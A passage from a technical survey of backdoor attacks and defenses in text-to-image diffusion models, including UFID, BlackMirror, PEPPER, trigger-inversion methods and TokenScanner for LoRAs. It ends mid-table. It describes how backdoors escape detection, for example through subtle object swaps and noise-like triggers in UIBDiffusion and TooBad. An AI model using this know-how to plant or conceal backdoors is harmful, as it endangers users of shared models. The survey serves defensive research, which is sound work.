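Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed *UFID* for defenders with only black-box access to the model. It adds phrases chosen at random from a large pool, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", to the end of the prompt and checks whether the image changes. A clean prompt should produce varied images, whereas a prompt with a trigger that always produces the same cat will keep producing that cat.

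By default, UFID makes four altered prompts and generates an image from each, plus one from the original. An image encoder, usually CLIP, turns the images into vectors. UFID treats the images as the points of a graph and connects every pair with a line whose weight is their cosine similarity. The score is the density of this graph:

DS = Σ_{m<n} sim(y_m, y_n) / (M(M − 1))

where y_m and y_n are two images and M is the number of altered prompts. Apart from a constant factor, this is the average similarity over all pairs. UFID flags the prompt if the density is above a threshold.

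To set the threshold, the defender generates an image from each of 20 clean prompts, calculates each image's average similarity to the other 19, and takes the highest average. This threshold is questionable because it is based on images of unrelated things, while the test compares images whose prompts are mostly the same and which would be fairly similar even without a backdoor.

The paper also offers a proof that triggered images vary less than clean ones. But the proof assumes that clean outputs have a larger variance by a certain margin, and it concerns random noise added to the input, not phrases added to a prompt. It therefore gives little reason to expect UFID to work on a new text trigger.

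In tests with captions of celebrity faces, UFID's AUROC was 96% for VillanDiffusion, 90% for Rickrolling with a replaced prompt, 87% for Rickrolling with a changed style and 82% for a personalization backdoor. To look for noise triggers, UFID adds a little extra noise to the starting noise instead of adding words to a prompt. Its AUROC for these triggers was between 96% and 100%.

A backdoor that changes only part of the image can escape, because everything else still follows the altered prompt. If BadT2I turns a motorbike into a bicycle, the bicycle can appear in as many different scenes as the motorbike would have. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, measured the average similarity within UFID's sets of images:

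| Backdoor | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Rickrolling, cat | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 0.799 | 0.806 |
| BadT2I, cat in place of a dog | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.748 | 0.764 |

The difference is obvious for the first two backdoors. For the other four, it is at most 0.02, so a single threshold would be of little use.

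Guan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with BadT2I and suggest adding a second score, which is higher when CLIP measures a poor match between the prompt and the image. With it, they report AUROCs of 90% for the patch, 94% for the object and 86% for the style. These results are hard to reconcile with BlackMirror's measurements, in which the average match between prompt and image was 0.3206 for clean prompts and 0.3203 for prompts that triggered the patch. Guan and colleagues tested the enhanced version on only 100 prompts per backdoor, so a defender should not count on it.

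### Comparing the picture with the request

CLIP's overall match score misses small changes because it summarizes the entire prompt and picture. BlackMirror instead compares the prompt and picture item by item. It needs only the prompt, the images, and two ordinary AI models, one that reads text and one that answers questions about pictures.

For example, an invisible trigger that turns dogs into cats might precede the prompt "A dog sleeps on a bed near the window". In the MirrorMatch stage, the language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog, bed and window. The vision model describes the picture five times, and BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least three of the descriptions: cat, bed and window. The bed and window match. The cat is new and the dog is missing, so both are suspicious.

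Most such differences are harmless. Image models add trees and chairs that nobody requested, and vision models make mistakes. The next stage, MirrorVerify, therefore checks whether a difference persists. It randomly removes matching objects from the prompt, so one variant might be about a dog near a window with no bed, and generates five new images. The vision model then answers whether each contains a cat. For each image i, its probability of answering "yes" is

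s_i = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

where l_yes and l_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers. BlackMirror averages s_i over the five images. For missing objects it uses 1 − s_i. It flags the prompt if the highest average for any suspicious object exceeds 0.999.

This is a very strict threshold. If four answers have a probability of 0.9999 and the fifth has 0.98, the average is 0.996 and the prompt passes. Detection also depends heavily on the exact value. For BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor, a threshold of 0.5 caught every triggered prompt but flagged half of the clean ones. At 0.999, recall was 90% and the false positive rate was 14%. At 0.9999, recall fell to 50% and the false positive rate did not fall.

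BlackMirror checks for patches and styles with separate questions, such as whether any region of the picture looks pasted in. The defender doesn't need to know which kind of backdoor is present but must have anticipated that kind, so a target that isn't an object, patch or style might go unnoticed.

| Backdoor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, cat | 100% | 4.0% |
| Personalization, cat in place of a dog | 95.7% | 0% |
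| EvilEdit, zebra in place of a cat | 85.7% | 10.3% |
| BadT2I, cat in place of a dog | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| BadT2I, patch | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 100% | 20.0% |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 96.0% | 28.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 100% | 28.1% |
| Average | 95.4% | 15.1% |

The average F1 was 89.5%, compared with 72.3% for UFID, whose false positive rate was 48.8%. UFID did better only on VillanDiffusion's fixed image, the kind of target UFID was designed for. The paper's text gives false positive rates below 5% for BadT2I and EvilEdit, but its table shows 14.3% and 10.3%.

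BlackMirror's performance comes mostly from its verification stage. Without that stage, it flagged 93% of clean prompts. Giving the vision model the whole task directly produced an F1 of only 69.3%, so using a capable model does not fully explain the gain.

A second round of tests with other targets had similar averages, but BlackMirror's recall was only 52% when BadT2I replaced a motorbike with a bicycle. One possible cause is that the language model treats the two words as descriptions of the same thing. DAA also struggled when BadT2I swapped similar things, so an attacker who is content with a subtle change has a fair chance of escaping both detectors.

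BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt on two RTX 3090 cards, and UFID took 24.0. Most of that time goes to generating extra images, and a customer of a hosted service would also have to pay for them.

### Rewriting every prompt

If small changes can break a trigger, a defender might change every prompt without trying to identify the bad ones. Chew and colleagues tested this idea, which they called textual perturbation, in 2024. Their program replaces foreign look-alike characters with Latin ones, swaps words for synonyms or translations, and inserts or deletes letters at random. "Beautiful car" might become "beautful car", which still produces a car but no longer activates the backdoor.

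The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero for Rickrolling and the Textual Inversion backdoor. It fell from 99% to 28% for one VillanDiffusion trigger and from 100% to 30% for another. The team measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. A lower value means they are more alike. FID improved for every backdoor, for example from 41.4 to 31.3 for Rickrolling, but the paper doesn't explain why misspelled captions should give better images.

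These results depend on knowing the attack, because the team chose different settings for each one, including how many words to change and whether to use synonyms. They left the search for a common setting to future work. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) reports that when IBA's developers applied stronger settings, IBA still succeeded 35% of the time and clean prompts produced much worse images.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PEPPER*, tried to make the rewriting less destructive. The language model GPT-4.1 replaces the words of each prompt with others that differ in meaning but describe something that looks the same, and adds a few harmless details. For example, "latte coffee" becomes a "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage".

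The change in meaning is deliberate because a backdoor can also respond to phrases close to its trigger. In one example, a model with a backdoor for "beautiful cat" still produced the target, a zebra, after the phrase was changed to "pretty neko". According to the paper, the extra details should dilute the trigger's share of attention, because M tokens receiving equal attention would each have a share of 1/M. But Stable Diffusion pads all prompts to 77 tokens, so M doesn't change, and a strong trigger takes more than an equal share. Longer prompts still weakened several attacks in practice.

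The table shows the results for short prompts such as "a photo of beautiful car", with CLIP judging whether the target appeared.

| Attack and trigger | Success, no defense | Success, PEPPER | FID, no defense | FID, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, two characters | 100% | 0% | 12.7 | 27.0 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 13.4 | 33.5 |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 100% | 1% | 12.0 | 36.3 |
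| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 12.1 | 38.0 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 21.6 | 50.4 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% | 0% | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 100% | 10% | 79.9 | 74.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 26.6 | 32.4 |

PEPPER disabled most of the triggers but did nothing against "latte coffee", whose backdoor still succeeded 81% of the time with longer prompts. EvilEdit's success rate with longer prompts was about 3% or less, but this is not evidence that PEPPER works, because the attack hardly worked on those prompts even without a defense. The paper did not test BadT2I or IBA.

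On EvilEdit's "mb pen" backdoor, PEPPER suppressed the attack better than textual perturbation and damaged image quality less. The attack success rate was 1% with PEPPER, at an FID of 38.0, and 63% with textual perturbation, at an FID of 85.1. Simple paraphrasing kept FID at 11.2 but left the backdoor fully working.

PEPPER still reduces image fidelity for every user because it rewrites clean prompts too. FID more than doubled for several of the short-prompt models and rose by about 8 to 10 points with longer prompts. Chew and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to small differences in style, but some rewrites change the content. One changed a "high stone tower" to a "tall granite pillar". Another treated the meaningless trigger "sks" as the name of a rifle and described a workbench covered with guns and ammunition boxes.

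Rewriting can also be combined with detection. Using UFID and PEPPER together reduced the success rate to zero for all nine short-prompt triggers when GPT-4o judged the images. However, CLIP still detected the target in 30% of the images for "beautiful cat".

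## Recovering triggers hidden in the noise input

Trigger inversion needs only the model, whereas the detectors described so far also need a triggered prompt. Researchers have developed it mainly for noise triggers. Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion and Diff-Cleanse all search for a possible trigger, then test whether it is evidence of a backdoor. The test is necessary because the search returns a pattern even when the model is clean.

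The tests of these defenses used fairly small models that generate images from noise, without a text prompt. Most were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, or CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity faces. The backdoors came from three attacks: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and the noise-triggered version of VillanDiffusion.

### Why the model gives the trigger away

Ordinary training mixes an image with noise. To plant a backdoor, the attacker also trains the network on mixtures of the target, noise and the trigger:

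x_t = a(t)·x_0 + b(t)·ε + c(t)·r

Here x_0 is the target, ε is Gaussian noise and r is the trigger. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that all three attacks fit this formula. As t rises from 0 to its maximum T, the target's weight falls from 1 to almost 0 and the trigger's rises from 0 to 1. Partway through, a BadDiffusion mixture might be 0.5x_0 + 0.87ε + 0.5r. At T, only ε + r remains, so the input comes from N(r, I) instead of N(0, I), whatever the target is.

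Generation runs this process in reverse. The network has to remove the trigger along with the noise, a little at each step, or the trigger would still be visible in the finished picture. In BadDiffusion, for example, the network does so by including some multiple of r in its noise prediction for a triggered input. A defender can search for a pattern that the network removes in this way, even if the defender doesn't know which picture the pattern leads to.

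Suppose an image is a single number and the hidden trigger is 3. At the first denoising step the input is almost pure noise, so a clean network's best prediction is roughly the input itself. If the defender shifts the input by τ, the average prediction also shifts by about τ. The backdoored network does the same for small shifts, but for inputs around 3 it has learned to predict only half of the shift. The defender tries several values of τ, averages the prediction over many noise samples, and compares the average with τ/2. With invented numbers, the results might be:

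| Candidate τ | Average prediction | τ/2 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The mismatch disappears at 3, which is the trigger, but also at 0, which is ordinary noise. A search that starts too close to 0 may return to 0 and miss the trigger.

A trigger for a CIFAR-10 model has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three color channels), too many to try every combination. The defender therefore uses an optimizer that adjusts all the values in small steps until the mismatch is small.

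### Elijah: one denoising step, then a look at the pictures

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, built the first defense of this kind for diffusion models. Its loss is the mismatch from the example, applied to a whole image:

Loss(τ) = ‖E_ε[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

M is the network's noise prediction, E_ε is the average over noise samples, and λ is the fraction of the trigger that the prediction should contain. Elijah uses only the first denoising step because the defender already knows the input distribution there and would have to run the model to obtain it for any later step. An and colleagues set λ to 0.5 because it gave the best detection when they tried values from 0 to 1 on some of their models, so the choice depends partly on the attacks it was meant to detect.

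Elijah then adds the recovered trigger to 16 samples of noise and generates a picture from each. If the model has a backdoor and the trigger is good enough, all 16 pictures should show the target. The "uniformity score" is the average distance between pairs of pictures, so a low score means the pictures are alike, which suggests a backdoor. A second measure, total variation, is how much neighboring pixels differ. It is high for the noisy, broken pictures that a clean model tends to produce when its input has an unfamiliar shift.

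The defender needs other models for comparison to decide from the two measurements whether a model is backdoored. If only clean models are available, the defender can set a threshold that 5% of those models would fail. If some backdoored models are also available, the defender can train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. An and colleagues trained theirs on attacks other than the one being tested.

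An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, including some that work on pixels and some that work on latents. The random forest was right 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack and model type. The uniformity threshold alone was right at least 92% of the time. They give no running time for the inversion, but it takes at most 100 rounds of optimization and never runs more than one denoising step.

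The recovered trigger usually differed from the attacker's, which suggests that a backdoor responds to a range of patterns. An and colleagues could disable the original trigger in 20 training updates by teaching the model to treat noise with the recovered trigger like ordinary noise. But when they ran the inversion again, they found another trigger that still produced the target. To remove the backdoor properly, they had to add ordinary training on clean images, which the model itself could generate.

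An and colleagues also tried to evade their own defense. They trained one backdoor to suppress the shift at the first step and another to introduce it only from the second step onward, but neither backdoor worked.

### TERD: comparing two noise samples

Mo and colleagues object to two assumptions behind Elijah. The fraction λ depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know. The pictures also don't have to look alike, because TrojDiff can make a model produce varied images of a whole class, such as horses.

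Mo and colleagues use two noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂, with the same candidate trigger so that they don't have to choose λ. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the samples are 0.2 and −1.1 and the candidate is the true trigger, 3. The backdoored network predicts 1.7 and 0.4. Subtracting the noise leaves a remainder of 1.5 in both cases, so their difference is zero. If the attack had used another fraction, the remainders might both be 0.9, but their difference would still be zero. A wrong candidate gives the network inputs it never trained on, so the remainders will usually differ.

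The full loss is

L(r) = ‖[F(x_t(ε₁, r), t) − ε₁] − [F(x_t(ε₂, r), t) − ε₂]‖ − w‖r‖

where F is the noise prediction and w is a small weight. The last term rewards larger triggers and so keeps the search from settling at zero.

Apart from a constant factor, the first term is a lower bound on the loss the attacker minimized during training, so a trigger that the model has learned well must make the term small. But any pattern that shifts both predictions equally would also bring the term to zero, so a low loss is a reason to examine a candidate but not proof that it is the trigger.

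Comparing two samples cancels the unknown fraction of the trigger, but the formula for x_t also contains the target. TERD handles this in two stages. The first stage uses only the noisiest 1% of noise levels, where the target has almost vanished, and substitutes random noise for the target. Mo and colleagues prove that the gap between the real and substitute distributions can only shrink as noise increases. After 3,000 rounds, the refinement stage generates a picture from the current trigger in ten denoising steps and uses it as an estimate of the target. With this estimate, TERD can also use the least noisy levels, for another 1,000 rounds.

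The refinement could fail if the first estimate of the trigger were poor, because the picture would not resemble the target. In an ablation study, the detection rates for clean and backdoored models averaged 61% with the first stage alone, 89% with refinement alone (starting from random values), and 100% with both stages.

### Judging the trigger instead of the pictures

TERD then checks how far the recovered trigger would move the starting noise from normal. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the trigger shifts one value by r_i and leaves the spread unchanged, the divergence is r_i²/2. TERD calculates this for every value in the image, then takes the mean and variance of the results.

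Suppose the image has four values. A trigger that shifts all four by 1 gives divergences of 0.5 each, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0. A patch that shifts only one value, by 2, gives divergences of 2, 0, 0 and 0, with the same mean but a variance of 0.75. The mean therefore reveals faint triggers spread over the whole image, and the variance helps detect small patches. On a clean model, the search should end near a shift of zero, where the mean and variance are both low.

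A defender with clean models can flag any model whose mean or variance is more than three standard deviations above the clean models' values. Mo and colleagues used 100 clean models to set these limits. They also trained a small neural network on five clean models and 50 models with the same type of BadDiffusion backdoor.

The main test covered 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Both versions of TERD classified all of them correctly. They also made no errors on models that generate faces, using the settings learned from CIFAR-10. Elijah did badly on the CIFAR-10 test. We can score it by averaging its accuracy on clean models and its accuracy on backdoored models, so that guessing would give 50%. With the trained detector, Elijah scored 76% on BadDiffusion, 50% on TrojDiff and 33% on VillanDiffusion.

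One inversion took between 11 and 24 minutes on an A100 graphics card. Training one of the models from scratch took 30 hours or more, so Mo and colleagues consider the inversion time small. The total time might still be a problem for a site that hosts thousands of models, but it would have to check each model only once.

A recovered trigger can also be used to check individual inputs. TERD tests whether a noise sample is more likely under N(0, I) or N(r, I), which takes about 3 milliseconds. If the noise were a single value and the trigger were 3, the threshold would be 1.5, and about 7% of clean samples would exceed it. For a real image, the test combines evidence from thousands of values. If ‖r‖ were 20, the threshold would be ten standard deviations from the clean mean, and errors would almost never occur. Mo and colleagues found no errors in tests with 50,000 samples. DisDet, an earlier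 defense, also checks the supplied noise for a shifted distribution, but without first recovering a trigger.

### PureDiffusion: following the trigger through more steps

*TERD*'s perfect scores came from triggers such as gray boxes and small stop signs. PureDiffusion, the defense half of *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, was designed for larger and more complicated ones. It extends Elijah's loss from the first denoising step to the first 50:

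L_MDS = E‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t r‖²

where ε_θ is the network's noise prediction. (MDS stands for "multi-timestep distribution shift".) The difficulty is that every step has its own fraction λ_t. For BadDiffusion, the paper derives it by matching the amount of trigger that the attacker added at each step with the amount that the network should remove:

λ_t ≈ (1 − √α_t)·√(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

The number α_t controls how much of the image remains after one step of added noise, and ᾱ_t is the product of these values up to step t. At the noisiest step, α_t is typically 0.98 and ᾱ_t is close to 0, which makes λ_t about 0.50. This helps explain why Elijah's choice worked at all. Mo and colleagues give an equivalent formula but put its value at 1, which would require α_t to be close to 0.

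Calculating λ_t this way requires the defender to know which formula the attacker used, but not the trigger or target. PureDiffusion offers an alternative for defenders who cannot see the model's settings. The defender plants a backdoor with their own trigger in a copy of the model, then measures λ_t as the fraction of that trigger that appears in the predictions at each step. In one dimension, if the defender's trigger is 2 and the average prediction is 0.9, λ_t is 0.45. The fractions varied little between triggers and targets, so the defender can reuse them to search for the attacker's trigger. But the defender must still choose a method for planting the test backdoor, and the fractions could be different if the attacker used another method.

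A second loss, L_DC (for "denoising consistency"), needs no fractions. Like TERD's, it compares two noise samples with the same candidate trigger and subtracts the known noise from each prediction. The remainders should match if both samples are being denoised toward the same target. PureDiffusion minimizes L_MDS first and L_DC afterward because the losses have different strengths. In the ablation study, triggers from L_MDS alone produced the target 93% of the time but did not look much like the originals. Triggers from L_DC alone were closer to the originals but produced the target only 73% of the time. Using both losses gave the best result on each measure.

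PureDiffusion combines Elijah's and TERD's approaches to detect backdoors. It flags a model if the recovered trigger has an unusually high KL divergence, or if images made with ordinary noise differ from one another at least five times as much as images made with the trigger do.

The tests used 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, mainly trained on CIFAR-10. The default triggers came with the attacks, and the difficult ones included warning signs and a large stop sign. The table gives detection accuracy.

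| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, default | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 33.4% | 41.2% | 95.1% |
| TrojDiff, default | 57.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 38.2% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 27.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 28.3% | 32.6% | 82.7% |

Two thirds of the models had backdoors, so a detector that flagged every model would be 67% accurate, and one that flagged none would be 33% accurate. On difficult triggers, TERD caught only 12% of the models backdoored with BadDiffusion and 6% of those backdoored with VillanDiffusion. PureDiffusion caught 76% of the VillanDiffusion models and wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean models.

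PureDiffusion's developers chose which triggers counted as difficult, which gave them some control over the comparison. Even so, the comparison shows that TERD's 100% result depended on the triggers used in TERD's own test. Elijah's results also vary widely between papers, even for default triggers, so a defender should not rely on the accuracy that a method's own developers report.

PureDiffusion is much faster than TERD, taking about 40 seconds per inversion on an RTX 4090. It saves time by stopping after 50 of these models' roughly 1,000 denoising steps. Using more steps improved the recovered triggers but took more time and memory.

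### Diff-Cleanse: searching for anything that makes pictures alike

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for a pattern that makes the finished pictures resemble one another, rather than looking for a shift in the noise predictions. In each round, it adds a candidate pattern to a batch of noise, generates the pictures and passes them to CLIP's image encoder. The loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the resulting vectors.

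With this loss alone, the search also finds patterns in clean models that make all their pictures alike, but these pictures tend to be solid black or random noise. Diff-Cleanse therefore adds a penalty for pictures whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is below 0.1 or above 8.5. Ordinary pictures fall well between these limits. The penalty raised accuracy from 65% on BadDiffusion, 51% on VillanDiffusion and 75% on TrojDiff to at least 97% on all three. An attacker could presumably avoid detection by choosing a plain black target, although such a target would do little harm.

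A model counts as backdoored if at least half of the pictures form a group of close matches, with cosine similarities above 0.9. This method has an advantage over the other three because the defender does not need other models for comparison. The main text gives 0.9 as the threshold in all experiments, but the appendix gives 0.75 for backdoors whose target is a class of images. A defender who doesn't know the target would not know which threshold to use, and the lower one could cause more false alarms on clean models.

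Jiang and colleagues tested Diff-Cleanse on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Its accuracy was between 97% and 100%, depending on the attack and model type. They also ran Elijah, which was 100% accurate on BadDiffusion but only 50% to 62% accurate on some types of VillanDiffusion model. The triggers Diff-Cleanse recovered produced the target 83% to 100% of the time when the target was a single image, and a little over 70% of the time when it was a class.

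The method takes a lot of computation because every round generates a batch of up to 100 small pictures, and a search can last 100 rounds. For BadDiffusion, Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 denoising steps per picture, so a 100-round search runs 100,000 steps, each on the whole batch. For the other two attacks, they used a faster sampling method with 50 steps, which reduces the total to 5,000.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the defender has white-box access, although they call the inversion "black box". The inversion relies on the pictures, but the repair stage needs the weights. This stage removes the 1% to 2% of the network's channels that matter most to the backdoor and least to normal pictures, then briefly retrains the model.

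TrojDiff further complicates any test that relies on generated images. An and colleagues point out that its trigger works only if the software also switches to a special denoising procedure. The defender would have to know about that procedure and use it to make the target appear.

### Triggers that resemble ordinary noise

TERD's test relies on the trigger shifting the noise noticeably. Since the divergence depends on the square of the shift, a trigger half as strong produces only a quarter of the divergence. Mo and colleagues tested whether weaker triggers could evade detection by scaling down the original ones. At a tenth of the original strength, TERD got worse at detecting TrojDiff, but the model's ordinary pictures also got worse. They concluded that an attacker would gain little, because users would notice the damage.

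When PureDiffusion constrained triggers to resemble Gaussian noise, the results were less reassuring. The test on the trigger itself, which follows TERD's, detected only 24% of the backdoored models, while the test on the generated images detected 97%. Combining the two tests gave an accuracy of 97.8%. For models with three different targets, the image test detected only 52% of the backdoors, while the trigger test detected 97%. These results are good evidence for using both tests, but both depend on first finding a working trigger.

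*UIBDiffusion* (2024) introduced an attack designed to prevent trigger recovery. It adapts patterns originally developed to fool image classifiers into triggers that are hard to see and that inversion methods fail to recover. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) went further by optimizing the trigger for the diffusion model itself while keeping it close to ordinary noise. The idea has a precedent in Truong and Le's earlier paper, *PureDiffusion*. In nearly half of its test cases, the recovered trigger worked better than the attacker's own, so an attacker could use the same search to strengthen a backdoor.

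Truong and Le tested three of the defenses on both attacks, with a conventional VillanDiffusion backdoor for comparison. The table shows the share of backdoored models each defense detected.

| Defense | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| TERD | 86.2% | 0% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% | 0% |

PureDiffusion's 0% conflicts with its earlier 97.8% on triggers that resembled noise. Most likely, the inversion recovered a working trigger in the earlier test but not in this one. A working trigger would have made the pictures nearly identical, and PureDiffusion would have flagged the model. Truong and Le have no obvious motive to understate their own defense's performance, and they found that the limit on the trigger's strength accounted for most of the evasion. Without that limit, PureDiffusion again caught every backdoored model.

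Some of the other figures in this test are hard to interpret. *TooBad* also reports an accuracy of 0% for every defense on both attacks, which would mean that the defenses wrongly flagged every clean model too. This is implausible because PureDiffusion made no mistakes in the VillanDiffusion comparison. The recovered triggers were also about 40 units away from the real ones. A trigger that resembles ordinary noise is close to zero, so a recovered pattern that far from it must be strong, and TERD's test should detect strong patterns. Until another team repeats the test, the safest conclusion is that these attacks can defeat the three defenses, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Truong and Le did not test Diff-Cleanse.

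The main difficulty is recovering the trigger, since even a faint one can be easy to detect once it is known. Suppose a trigger shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1. No single value would look unusual, and the divergence per value would be only 0.005. But the trigger's total length would be about 5.5, so the likelihood comparison that TERD uses for individual inputs would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

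### Why prompts need a different search

None of the four teams tested a text trigger. An and colleagues consider only attacks that use the noise input, and PureDiffusion excludes attacks on text encoders. Mo and colleagues set text triggers aside because they think purifying the text encoder or having people inspect prompts would deal with them easily, and Jiang and colleagues give a similar reason. This seems too optimistic, because VillanDiffusion's text version, BadT2I and EvilEdit all leave the encoder unchanged, and a person reading IBA's reordered sentences would see nothing odd.

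The same methods would not help with a text-triggered model. A text trigger leaves the starting noise unchanged, so a perfect inversion would return zero and the model would pass as clean.

The defender would have to search the prompt instead, which is made of discrete tokens. An optimizer can adjust a token's vector gradually, but the result will normally lie between the vectors of real tokens. Suppose each token were a single number, the vocabulary contained only 1, 2 and 5, and the trigger was 5. If the search ended at 3.4, the nearest token would be 2, which would not activate the backdoor. Noise can take any value, so 3.4 would be a valid input and might be close enough to 5 to activate it.

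Similar pictures are also weaker evidence of a backdoor when the model takes prompts. Without a prompt, a clean model should turn different noise samples into different pictures, so a pattern added to the noise that makes them all alike is suspicious. But prompts normally make pictures alike in some respects. "A red apple on a white table" will produce much the same scene from any starting noise, so a search for text that makes the pictures uniform could return a harmless description.

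## Finding trigger words without a triggered prompt

Someone who has just downloaded a model has no triggered prompt to inspect, so they have to search for a text trigger using only the model. The simplest search would try every possible sequence of tokens. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion ordered pairs and 118 trillion sequences of three. In T2IShield's experiments, generating a picture took 14 seconds on an RTX 3080. At that speed, generating one picture for every token would take about eight days, and one for every pair would take more than a thousand years. The defender would also have to spot the backdoor's target among those pictures without knowing what it looks like.

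A defender who suspects a particular target has the easier task of determining whether a fine-tuned model has learned to generate that specific concept, which *What Lurks Within?* (2025) calls "concept auditing." Without a suspected target, the defender needs another way to narrow the search.

A defender can look for the trigger in the model's weights. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) does this for LoRAs by scanning the whole vocabulary, without generating any images. LoRAs are a sensible place to start because they are so common. Liu and Zhang cite a June 2026 count by Hugging Face in which more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were LoRA-based. The defender needs the LoRA, its base model and a set of LoRAs believed to be clean, but no examples of backdoors.

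### What repeated training leaves in a LoRA

A LoRA leaves the base model's weight matrix W unchanged and adds an update ΔW. For an input vector h, the layer's output becomes (W + ΔW)h, so ΔWh is the LoRA's contribution. In the key and value layers of cross-attention, h is a token's vector from the text encoder.

Training builds ΔW from many small corrections. For training example i, let δ_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to ΔW is then δ_i h_iᵀ, and training subtracts a small multiple η of it. The trigger's vector h_i varies with the rest of the caption, so Liu and Zhang split it into a part h̄ that all the captions share and a remainder ε_i. After n triggered examples,

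ΔW ≈ −η (Σ_i δ_i) h̄ᵀ − η Σ_i δ_i ε_iᵀ

The second sum stays small if the remainders are small or tend to cancel out. The LoRA's response to any token with vector h is then

ΔWh ≈ −η (Σ_i δ_i)(h̄ᵀh)

The last factor measures how far h points in the trigger's direction. Suppose h̄ is (1, 0), the trigger's vector in a test prompt is (0.9, 0.4) and an unrelated token's vector is (0.1, 1.0). The two vectors are about equally long, but the factors are 0.9 and 0.1, so the response to the trigger is nine times as large as the response to the unrelated token.

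Liu and Zhang checked this by varying the share of training captions that contained the trigger. As the share increased, the trigger generally rose toward the top of the vocabulary ranking.

The derivation is approximate because a LoRA's ΔW is the product of two smaller matrices, and training adjusts those matrices rather than ΔW itself. The argument also applies to any word that training repeats, including the activation word that a harmless LoRA may use to call up a character or style, so a strong response to one odd word can be innocent. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hosting platform. About a fifth came with detailed training records, and 12.4% of those used a rare trigger word, such as "sks" or "f10wer3".

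### From token scores to a verdict

TokenScanner inserts every token in the vocabulary into four short templates, such as "a photo of" and "an object near". At each cross-attention layer it multiplies the sizes of the LoRA's responses in the key and value layers:

‖ΔW_K h‖ · ‖ΔW_V h‖

The token's U-Net score is the median over layers and templates. If the LoRA also changes the text encoder, the token gets a second score, which is the distance between its vectors from the original and altered encoders.

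TokenScanner judges the LoRA as a whole by dividing the sum of the five highest U-Net scores by the sum of the 20 highest. If all 20 were equal, the ratio would be 0.25. If five tokens scored 10 and the next 15 scored 2, it would be 50/80, or about 0.63. A high ratio means the LoRA responds unusually strongly to a handful of tokens. For the text encoder, TokenScanner uses the highest token score.

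The two results have different scales, so TokenScanner converts each to a percentile among clean reference LoRAs that alter the same parts of the model. It uses the higher percentile as the LoRA's score and flags the LoRA if that score reaches the 90th percentile of the reference scores. This threshold implies a false positive rate of roughly 10%.

Liu and Zhang also tried using the highest U-Net score, or the average of the top five, instead of the ratio. Both measures detected slightly more backdoors, including all of those made with VillanDiffusion. But the VillanDiffusion LoRAs were trained on much more data than the public clean ones, which raised their scores, so these simpler measures may have partly detected the size of the training set. The ratio is less sensitive to training set size. The text encoder score is a maximum, so it could have the same weakness.

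### Results on public LoRAs

The test included 840 backdoored LoRAs, 120 for each of seven settings, and 840 popular clean LoRAs from public sharing sites. All were for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family. Another 200 clean LoRAs served as references.

MasqLoRA's triggers are adjectives, and its backdoors alter both the text encoder and the U-Net. PoisonLoRA alters only the U-Net and has one version with a common keyword as the trigger and another with a secret one. Liu and Zhang adapted Rickrolling to LoRAs. The table shows how many backdoored LoRAs each method detected, and how often TokenScanner ranked a trigger token first or in the top five.

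| Attack | NaviT2I | GrainPS | TokenScanner | Trigger ranked first | Trigger in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | 96.7% | 94.2% | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, style | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, common keyword | 1.7% | 3.3% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
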